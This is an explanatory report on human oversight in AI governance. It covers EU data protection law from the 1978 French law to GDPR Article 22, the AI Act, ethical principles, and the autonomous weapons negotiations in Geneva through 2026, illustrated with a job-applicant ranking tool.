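# Human Oversight as a Requirement in AI Governance Texts: Law, Ethical Principles and Religious Teaching

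## What it means to require human oversight

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system, while it is in use, by people who can understand it, intervene in it and stop it. Legislators have required some version of it since the French data law of 1978, and expert groups, states debating autonomous weapons and religious authorities have since added their own. Most versions are short requirements that a human make the final decision, stay in control or remain responsible. They don't specify what the human does day to day, which is the subject of much of the dispute about oversight.

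The best-known phrase, "human in the loop", is little help by itself because it developed in several fields at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes its lineage in aviation, where the human is there to prevent accidental harm, from those in the weapons debate, where the human authorises grave actions, and in machine learning, where human corrections become training material. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that the phrase now covers both a person who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

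### A ranked list of applicants

The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked examples for the EU's AI Act of 2024, describes a software tool that ranks job applicants. The tool takes in CVs, education, past placements and ratings of social and emotional competence, compares them with the job description or with records of past hiring, and returns scores, labels such as "high fit" and a shortlist. Recruiters can review, override or supplement the list. In the Commission's view, the scores are still the primary input and could lower the ranking of candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities.

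The employer tells the applicants that a human decides. One recruiter could make that true by reading all 400 files, which would take a little over 33 hours at five minutes each. Another might read only the top ten, in under an hour. A third might open the list, notice nothing odd and sign it.

The recruiter who reads the top ten decides which of them gets the job, but the other 390 applicants were turned down without any person looking at them. Whether the employer's statement holds depends on whether shortlisting and choosing count as one decision or two, and the applicant in eleventh place would probably say two. Baum and Laux make the same point about cars, noting that a vehicle may need its driver to confirm every lane change but choose its route without asking, so no single label fits the whole vehicle.

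Reading all 400 files is safer, but the recruiter may still not be judging for herself. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, concludes from it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that where an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The order of work therefore matters, because a recruiter who reads the file before seeing the score can disagree with it, while one who sees "low fit" first may read the file looking for the reason. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. They admit that the test has no sharp boundary, since long exposure to a model can reshape an analyst's intuitions.

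### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A human is in the loop when no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. By that definition, the recruiter who signs without reading is in the loop, because no letter goes out unsigned. Baum and Laux accept this result. They argue that a mandatory sign-off is a gate, "however routine", but that a person who merely rubber-stamps provides no oversight.

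A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Here the tool sends out invitations and rejections on its own, and the recruiter sees them in a queue and can hold one back. Baum and Laux call this a switch. It is easiest to tell from a gate when the recruiter is off sick, because all 400 letters still go out, whereas a gate would keep the applicants waiting. On a screen the two can look nearly identical. In the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer acts at level five if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. A designer moves from one level to the other by changing what happens when the timer runs out.

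Timing matters for anyone on the loop. A recruiter who reviews Friday's rejections on Monday can adjust the tool for the next vacancy, but the candidates she would have kept have already received their rejection letters. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish between watching in real time, reviewing afterwards and setting limits in advance, such as a rule that the tool may never reject a candidate for a gap in employment. An individual applicant needs to know whether someone can step in before the output takes effect.

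A human in command controls whether, when and for what purpose an organisation uses the system. In the example, this is more likely to be the head of personnel than the recruiter. She may allow the tool for warehouse jobs and forbid it for apprenticeships, ask whether it has narrowed the firm's intake over three years, or stop using it. She does not need to read any applicant's file. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper that defines all three forms in a footnote, counts the decision not to use a system in a particular situation as part of human in command. Its other two definitions differ a little from those above. In the paper, human on the loop includes intervention during the system's design, and human in the loop means intervention in every decision cycle, which the Commission considered in many cases "neither possible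 nor desirable".

Each form of oversight has a drawback. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and when there are many decisions, reviewers begin to rubber-stamp them. Watching the system preserves its speed, but the watcher's attention fades. Setting objectives and reviewing overall results, which the book calls "over the loop" and which is close to being in command, works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining these forms according to what is at stake. The employer might have the head of personnel audit the results every quarter, a recruiter watch the queue, and a person read any application that mentions a disability before a reply is sent.

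The book also points out that nobody can approve every action of an AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself over a long task. But people may still be able to approve the few actions that matter most. For example, the employer could let an agent search for candidates all night and still require a recruiter's approval before it writes to any of them.

### Deciding, correcting, answering

The statement that a human decides tends to combine three separate requirements: that a person makes the decision, that a person can correct the system, and that a person is accountable for the result. An organisation can meet any one of these without meeting the others.

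Data protection lawyers usually treat the requirement that a person make the decision as a limit on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about someone in which no human plays a real part. They look for meaningful human involvement, which means a human role that could change the outcome. An outsider can easily mistake one kind of decision for the other. The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the rating.

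A person can have the power to correct a system without deciding any individual case, but using that power effectively requires more than a means of overriding the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisors had the authority to change the category. According to the EDPS, this authority was of little use because the advisors had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

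Baum and Laux would reserve the word oversight for this corrective role. Their overseer is someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene to substantially reduce risk. On their account, a recruiter who must approve every letter is an actor inside the process. She may oversee it as well, but the double role invites bias, so they suggest that someone structurally independent should review the overall pattern of results. Most policy texts use the word more loosely. The Commission's 2019 paper treats human in the loop as one way of achieving oversight. The looser usage is more practical for comparing documents whose drafters never made Baum and Laux's distinction.

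Accountability for the result is also separate from oversight. The employer can answer to all 390 rejected applicants, with reasons and compensation if needed, although nobody on its staff read their files. Conversely, a recruiter who signs under time pressure may take the blame for a fault she had no chance of noticing. The Commission's paper lists accountability, which covers audits, impact assessments and redress, separately from human agency and oversight. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. In the weapons debate, campaigners and diplomats tried to link control and responsibility with the phrase "meaningful human control", meaning enough human control to justify holding someone responsible. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that developers now offer "a human in the loop" as a general reassurance, with too little examination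 of what the human's oversight consists of.

### Who carries the duty

The AI Act divides the work between two parties, which *Article 3* defines. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. According to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), on the law blog Data Protection Report, a company that puts its own brand on another firm's high-risk system can take on the provider's role.

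The Act attaches its strictest duties for permitted uses to high-risk systems, which include tools for recruiting or selecting people. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 take the position that adding a recruiter does not change a tool's classification, because human involvement cannot change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. A recruitment tool can fall outside the category if it lacks influence on the result, and the Commission gives the example of software that merely schedules interviews. In another of its examples, a background-check tool stays high-risk even though a human formally reviews its findings, because in practice those findings heavily influence who advances.

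### The force of the different texts

The same sentence about human judgement carries different weight depending on who wrote it. Binding law is a text that courts and authorities can enforce. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Under an amending regulation in force since July 2026, however, the duties for recruitment systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Official commentary ranks below the law it explains. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

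A technical standard is a specification that a standards body writes and that companies may follow or ignore. Some standards have indirect legal effect. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, and under the AI Act a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Companies rely heavily on these standards, and Legal 500 reports that the EU legislature gave their late arrival as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

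Soft law consists of principles and recommendations that states or organisations endorse but no court enforces. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, are an example. The Commission said at the time that they created no new legal obligations. But human agency and oversight was the first of their seven requirements, and five years later the EU legislature made human oversight a legal duty.

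Religious teaching binds through conscience and, in some communities, through internal discipline. No regulator will fine an employer for disregarding the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal teaching letter that deals with AI, but a Catholic employer may well regard it as more than advice. The weight of a religious statement depends on who issued it and how the community assigns authority, which varies a great deal between churches and even more between religions. Religious teaching can also address matters that legislation leaves alone, such as how a manager ought to treat an applicant beyond what the rules require.

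### Two reasons for the requirement

One reason to require human oversight is that it makes outcomes better or safer. The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it prevents harm or promotes fairness. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the practical work, in which people watch for malfunctions and inaccurate or inappropriate behaviour and then intervene. On this view, the recruiter is a safeguard who catches the CV that the software misread.

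The other reason is that the person being judged is owed a judgement by a human. On this view, turning someone down is something one party does to another, so it calls for a moral agent, a being that can choose freely and bear responsibility for the choice. This is a question of dignity, which a tool's error rate does not settle. *Humanwashing* cites the philosopher Linda Eggert, who lists dignity, along with compliance and responsibility, among the problems with meaningful human control.

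The two reasons support different choices if the tool ranks the 400 applicants more accurately and fairly than any recruiter could. Someone who cares about outcomes would then want the recruiter to interfere less, and might move her hours into auditing, while someone who thinks the applicants are owed a human judgement would want her to go on reading applications. Having a person on the loop or in command can satisfy the concern for outcomes if errors fall, but a judgement owed to an applicant seems to need somebody who considers that applicant's file, at least when the applicant asks. An experiment in which reviewers missed most of a system's mistakes would seriously weaken the argument from outcomes. It would also weaken the argument from what people are owed, though less, since a recruiter who simply defers to the score has hardly given the applicant her judgement.

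## Data protection law and the right to a human decision, 1978–2018

The legal requirement goes back to a dispute over French government files. SAFARI, a project to use a single identification number across all public registers, caused an outcry in early 1974, and the prime minister forbade ministries to connect any more files without his permission. The government then appointed the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) to propose safeguards. Its report, known as the Tricot report, laid the groundwork for the data protection law of 6 January 1978. A later report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes the law as a reaction to the linking of files.

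The commission found few cases in which computers had already harmed anyone's freedom, and worried mostly about the future. One concern was the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. A program can rely on wrong data or on faulty reasoning that looks logical, but its results will still carry authority, and the people who ordered them usually have an interest in invoking it. The commission also feared that computing would sort people into categories and make those categories harder to escape. A bank might never give a bad customer a second chance, and trouble at school could follow someone for life.

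The commission wrote that people could use computers to inform and prepare a decision, as long as they really exercised their own judgement before making it. It considered leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to the machine a *démission*, an abdication. It made an exception for decisions that have to be automatic.

### Two rules in the law of 1978

Under Article 2 of the law, whose final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision that involves an assessment of human conduct may rest, even in part, on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions, such as those of a benefits office or a bank, may use such processing, but not as their sole basis. Article 3 gives people the right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind automated results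 used against them. The law also set up a supervisory commission, which could issue warnings and report offences to the public prosecutor.

France kept this distinction in 2018, when it adapted its law to new EU rules. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated it, and deputies adopted the text. The government has since told the Assemblée nationale that the rule for courts, now Article 47 of the law, is the main guarantee against a fully algorithmic justice system. The EU, however, adopted only the weaker rule, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

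### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required member states to pass laws granting every person the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000), only Spain and Portugal had followed the French example before then.

The European Commission gave similar reasons to the French commission. In 1990 it argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose the chance to do so when an institution decides solely on the basis of their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a machine's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This second argument is about the quality of the decision, so it also applies when a human formally makes it.

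Bygrave identifies four conditions for the right to apply. There must be a decision, it must have legal effects or significantly affect the person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and the processing must serve to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. He compares the right to a house of cards because it falls if any one condition fails. A cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty makes an automatic decision but doesn't evaluate the customer. A bank does evaluate the customer when it refuses credit after an automated analysis of their payment history. Bygrave is unsure whether an automated pension decision that looks only at income and assets counts as an evaluation of this kind.

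The word "solely" was the hardest to interpret. On a strict reading, no decision would be solely automated, since a person wrote every program. Bygrave proposed that a decision is solely automated when nobody actively exercises any real influence on the outcome, even if it is issued in someone's name. This fits the Commission's 1992 example, which said that an employer should not reject a job-seeker on the sole basis of a computerised psychological evaluation, or use such software to rank applicants by a personality test alone.

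Even when a person met all four conditions, Bygrave read the Directive as requiring the organisation only to review its criteria critically, not to change them. The Directive also allowed automated decisions made in the course of a contract if the person got what they had asked for or had suitable safeguards, such as a chance to put their point of view. Bygrave objected that getting what they had asked for could still harm the person. For example, a firm could hire someone based only on a psychometric test that was demeaning or that missed that they were qualified for a better post.

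He doubted that Article 15 would have much effect, because it was complex, there was little authoritative guidance on it, and fully automated decisions of this kind still seemed far from widespread. The principle also had little reach outside Europe. The "safe harbor" agreement of 2000, which set conditions for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, left it out.

### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

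The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 to replace the Directive, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Article 29 Working Party, an independent advisory body on data protection, published the main early guide to the article, *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, in 2017 and revised it in February 2018.

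The Working Party took "solely" to mean that no human is involved in the decision process. If a person reviews an automated recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision is not solely automated. A decision can be automated without profiling anyone. The guidelines treat a speeding fine based purely on a speed camera as an automated decision, although it would probably not have met the last of Bygrave's four conditions.

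A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit or refusing entry to a country. A similarly significant effect is harder to define. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". The Working Party added decisions on access to health services and university admission. It thought most targeted advertising would not have such an effect, but that repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty might.

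An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so the contract exception does not apply where a less intrusive method would work. But it accepted that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need a fully automated sift to make a shortlist. An employer with only 400 applicants would find it much harder to show necessity. The Working Party's position contrasts with the Commission's objection in 1992 to ranking applicants by a personality test alone.

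An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must supply the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. The human who intervenes must do more than confirm the result. According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of the October 2017 draft guidelines, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added.

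Recital 71 of the GDPR includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", which Article 22 omits. After 2016, commentators widely claimed that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of every automated decision. Other scholars replied that a recital helps to interpret a law but does not create a separate right, and that the binding articles require only meaningful information about the logic involved. Under that reading, a rejected applicant may know in general terms how the software scores people but not why it scored her low, which makes the decision hard to contest.

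An organisation that breaches Article 22 of the GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 1995 Directive had left sanctions to the member states.

### Adding a human

Article 22 applies only to decisions made without human involvement, so an organisation can avoid it by involving a person, but the Working Party wrote that it can't do so by "fabricating human involvement". A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and the person who carries it out needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in the data protection impact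 assessment that it must prepare before high-risk processing.

Baum and Laux observe that many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. The Working Party's test is stricter, because the recruiter who signs every letter unread is in the loop but would fail it.

A recruiter who has the authority, knows the job, opens each file and always agrees with the score is a harder case. She may agree because the scores are good or because she has stopped judging, and an outsider can't tell which from the results. Authority and competence are comparatively easy to document, since a job description and a training certificate provide much of the evidence. The deciding factor is her actual influence on the result, but the Working Party set no minimum time per case or expected rate of disagreement for measuring it.

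An employer who openly lets software reject applicants needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22, must tell applicants about the logic involved, and in most cases must offer them a human review. If the employer has a recruiter use the same software and can show that her part in the decision is meaningful, none of these requirements applies under Article 22. Other duties remain, including telling applicants that the employer profiles them and bases decisions on the profile. Applicants get the human decision that the rule exists to protect only if the recruiter judges properly. If she doesn't, they also have no right in practice to ask for one, because the evidence that her review was a formality is in the employer's own files.

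According to the book chapter *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Article 22 of the GDPR on its face protects people better than Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive did, but its practical impact is uncertain.

### A prohibition or a right to object

Lawyers also disagreed about what kind of rule Article 22 is. If it is a right that people have to invoke, a bank may refuse loans automatically until a customer objects, but if it is a prohibition, the bank may do so only under one of the three exceptions. The difference matters most to people who don't know that software turned them down and so wouldn't know to object.

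The disagreement was older than the GDPR. Bygrave pointed out that Article 15 required states to grant a right, which left them free to go further and prohibit automated decisions. Belgium did so, while Norway gave people a right they could choose to use. The United Kingdom also chose the weaker form. According to Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, the UK's Data Protection Act of 1998 merely let people send a written notice requiring an organisation not to make such decisions about them. A directive allowed these differences between countries, but a regulation has to mean the same thing everywhere.

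The wording of Article 22 favours the weaker reading, as a right that people must invoke rather than a prohibition. The article uses the word "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject. The EU's companion directive for police and criminal justice, also from 2016, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects or significant effects unless a law authorises them. This suggests that the legislature would have used similar language in Article 22 if it had intended a prohibition.

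The Working Party nevertheless concluded that Article 22 is a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected does nothing. It relied on recital 71, under which solely automated decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted cases, and inferred that they are not allowed otherwise. It also argued that a prohibition protects people automatically, which fits the GDPR's aim of giving them control over their data. Neither argument is conclusive, because the first rests on a recital and the second on a general purpose.

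The structure of Article 22 is a stronger reason to read it as a prohibition. A customer who has consented to an automated decision can still demand human intervention. If everyone else had only a right to ask for a human, they would be hardly better off than that customer, and the exceptions would make almost no difference. The EU Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case on credit scoring.

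## Ethical principles and the debate on weapons, 2012–2026

European lawyers were arguing over the word "solely" in data protection law, which protects customers, job applicants and benefit claimants. At the same time, defence ministries and campaigners were debating the harder question of whether a weapon may pick its own targets. They produced two rival phrases, "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control", and in 2026 states had still not settled the difference between them.

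### Judgement or control

The United States Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must review a new one before development and again before the armed forces field it. Some types are exempt, including human-supervised defences that protect crewed ships or bases from attacks too fast to handle one by one. A revision in January 2023 added a working group to support the reviews and kept the phrase on human judgement.

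The directive leaves open what "appropriate" means, and American officials have defended this as deliberate. They argue that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that judgement over the use of force differs from manual control of the weapon. On that reading, a commander who decides where, when and why to launch may have exercised all the judgement required, even if nobody approves the individual targets. The directive is also an internal policy, so the Department can rewrite it. Its deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

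Article 36, a British campaign group, takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In April 2013 it called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and a memorandum it published later that year explained what this involves. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the area, why a particular object has been proposed as a target, and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

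These conditions demand much more than the American wording, but they depend on how long one attack can last. A shell usually lands soon after the decision to fire. One person can also launch a drone that circles for ten hours before it finds a target, and by then that person's information is ten hours old.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to work out what "meaningful" requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do if the process that leads them to act responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to systems made up of machines, operators and designers, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

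One condition, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The other, tracing, requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

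An example from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) fits both conditions well. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. The bus can be a lawful target only during the first period. Suppose a commander launches an autonomous drone at eight in the morning to strike that type of bus on a certain road, and lets it search until evening. The bus returns to its ordinary route at noon, and the drone finds it at two.

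The commander wanted to hit the bus because it carried soldiers. The drone responds to a vehicle's outline and position, and since neither has changed, it attacks. The drone therefore fails the tracking condition, even though the commander launched it deliberately and had good information at the time. The armed force could fix this by ending the search after half an hour or fitting sensors that reliably detect who is on board. It could also send the drone only after tanks, which remain military objects all day, although their crews may still surrender.

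To apply the tracing condition, the investigator has to ask who understood the risk. The engineer knew that the drone recognised only outlines, but did not know that anyone would use it against buses. The commander knew about the bus but believed that the drone could tell soldiers from passengers. The lawyer who cleared the weapon had seen trials against tanks. Each knew part of what mattered, but none could have foreseen the strike, so the system fails this condition too.

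Training the commander in what the sensors detect would fix the tracing problem but not the tracking problem. If she knew the drone's limits and launched it anyway, the passengers' families would have someone to blame, but the drone would still have acted on a reason that had lapsed at noon. Conversely, a drone that reliably called off such attacks would satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody in the chain of command understood how it did so, but then nobody could properly answer for its first failure.

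Neither condition requires a human in the loop. A system in which a person approves each strike on a screen without knowing what the software has recognised could fail both, while a tightly limited system that nobody watches could in principle meet them. This is the theory's main advantage over simply requiring a person to press a button, but it also makes the theory hard to apply. An engineer has to know whose reasons count when the commander, the designer and the legislator disagree, and how closely the system must follow those reasons. The two conditions don't provide a way to determine either. The theory also would not satisfy someone who thinks that a person about to be killed is owed a human judgement at that moment.

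### General principles, 2017–2021

The general ethical texts on AI mostly avoided these difficulties by being brief. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. One is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. This is a version of human in command. The principle does not specify which humans choose, so an employer who decides to let software reject all 400 applicants seems to comply with it. Another principle calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but not for banning the weapons.

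The EU expert group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 gave more detail on method, describing three forms of human involvement that the European Commission repeated in its own paper. They also required that, other things being equal, a system be tested more extensively and governed more strictly the less oversight a person can exercise over it. An organisation may therefore make up for weak oversight with more testing and stricter governance, but the guidelines do not specify how much is needed. The group listed lethal autonomous weapons among its critical concerns and supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding European position on them.

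The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Under these principles, those who develop and operate AI should introduce safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context and the state of the art. Human determination was only an example, so an organisation could choose another safeguard. When the OECD revised the principles in May 2024, it replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and added that safeguards should address risks from misuse and from use outside a system's intended purpose. The revised principles also call for mechanisms, as appropriate, that allow people to override, repair or safely retire a system that threatens undue harm, but they don't specify who should have the power to use these mechanisms.

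*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent documents from governments, companies, advocacy groups and other bodies. The researchers coded the principles in each document by hand and grouped them under eight themes, one of which was "human control of technology". This theme covered the right to have a person review an automated decision, the ability to opt out of automated decisions, and more general calls for control, labelled "other/unspecified". About two thirds of the documents contained at least one of these principles, while all of them contained something on fairness.

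The comparison shows how common the idea had become among influential documents, but little about how much they required, because one vague sentence was enough to put a document under the theme. The review and opt-out principles, like Article 22 of the GDPR, give the person affected by a decision something specific to ask for, which a general call for control does not. The comparison covered documents chosen for their prominence and variety, so the share does not describe AI ethics texts as a whole.

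UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, produced the strongest wording. Its 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The United States had left UNESCO and was not among them. The Recommendation accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works better, but it reserves to humans the decision to cede control, and only in limited contexts. It states that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems" and calls for a final human determination where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

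Even this sentence has gaps. "As a rule" allows exceptions, but the Recommendation doesn't list any. "Ceded" could mean several things, so the commander in the bus example might insist that she made the decision herself at eight in the morning. Responsibility may also rest with "existing legal entities" instead of a natural person, so a company or a ministry can be responsible even if no particular person judged the case. UNESCO asks governments to report on what they have done, but it cannot punish them for doing nothing.

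### The talks in Geneva

Since 2014, states have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss when a person has ceded a decision to a weapon. The CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new measure. In 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) took over the discussions.

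The parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are much less firm on control, since interaction between humans and machines "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, provided that it ensures compliance with the law. A state could therefore accept them while relying for human control on what programmers did years before an attack.

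In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research, a team linked to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives the full wording in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft. The November 2024 version included a prohibition on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

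"Context-appropriate" is closer to the American "appropriate" than to the campaigners' "meaningful", and it did not specify when people must exercise control. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether people always need to exercise control while the weapon selects and engages its target, or whether they can sometimes do so indirectly beforehand.

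Early in 2026 he moved the control requirement from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The underlying dispute was whether human control is a new duty. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to limit harm to civilians. If human control is only a means of complying with those rules, a state that believes its weapon complies without it can argue that it has no further obligation.

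### What the 2026 text kept

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock" on the last scheduled day. The report contains a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, prohibitions that follow from existing law, and measures on risk and accountability.

The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. In a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the chair distinguishes a weapon sent against a particular formation that the attack's planners have picked out themselves from one that searches within a class of targets and selects which to engage. The second kind counts as autonomous. A drone looking for any bus of a certain type would probably count, while one sent after a single identified convoy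 probably would not.

The human oversight requirement changed in the final days. The ICRC had praised the July draft for its detailed measures on "human judgement and control" and wanted to keep them. The final phrase was "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the original order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

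Another late change affects what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair explains that he amended a paragraph because it is difficult to ensure that people understand. The new wording is about ensuring that they can understand. This is easier for a government to accept, but the tracing condition requires a person who actually understands.

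Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what else disappeared from the report, including references to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report now covers only humanitarian law, not international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the changes. The chair himself had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because some delegations would not accept "shall", which they associated with treaties, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. An earlier version, in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and keep a minimum number only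 for training and countermeasures.

The ICRC had already found two omissions in the July draft, which did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer included an earlier rule restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. That rule would have prohibited the attack on the bus, which was not military by nature. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups would acquire them.

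### Who resists a binding rule

Russia opposes a treaty because it considers existing law sufficient. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control was an important element in complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Even if he is right, that does not answer the objection that nobody should leave a killing to a machine, but the group's report no longer mentions ethics.

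The United States also prefers national guidelines, such as Directive 3000.09, and sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye does not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument. China abstains or waits, and the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, sees a calculated ambiguity in its support for a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

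Support for negotiations has grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's parties, which is more than half of them. The majority cannot force the others to negotiate, however, because the body decides by consensus.

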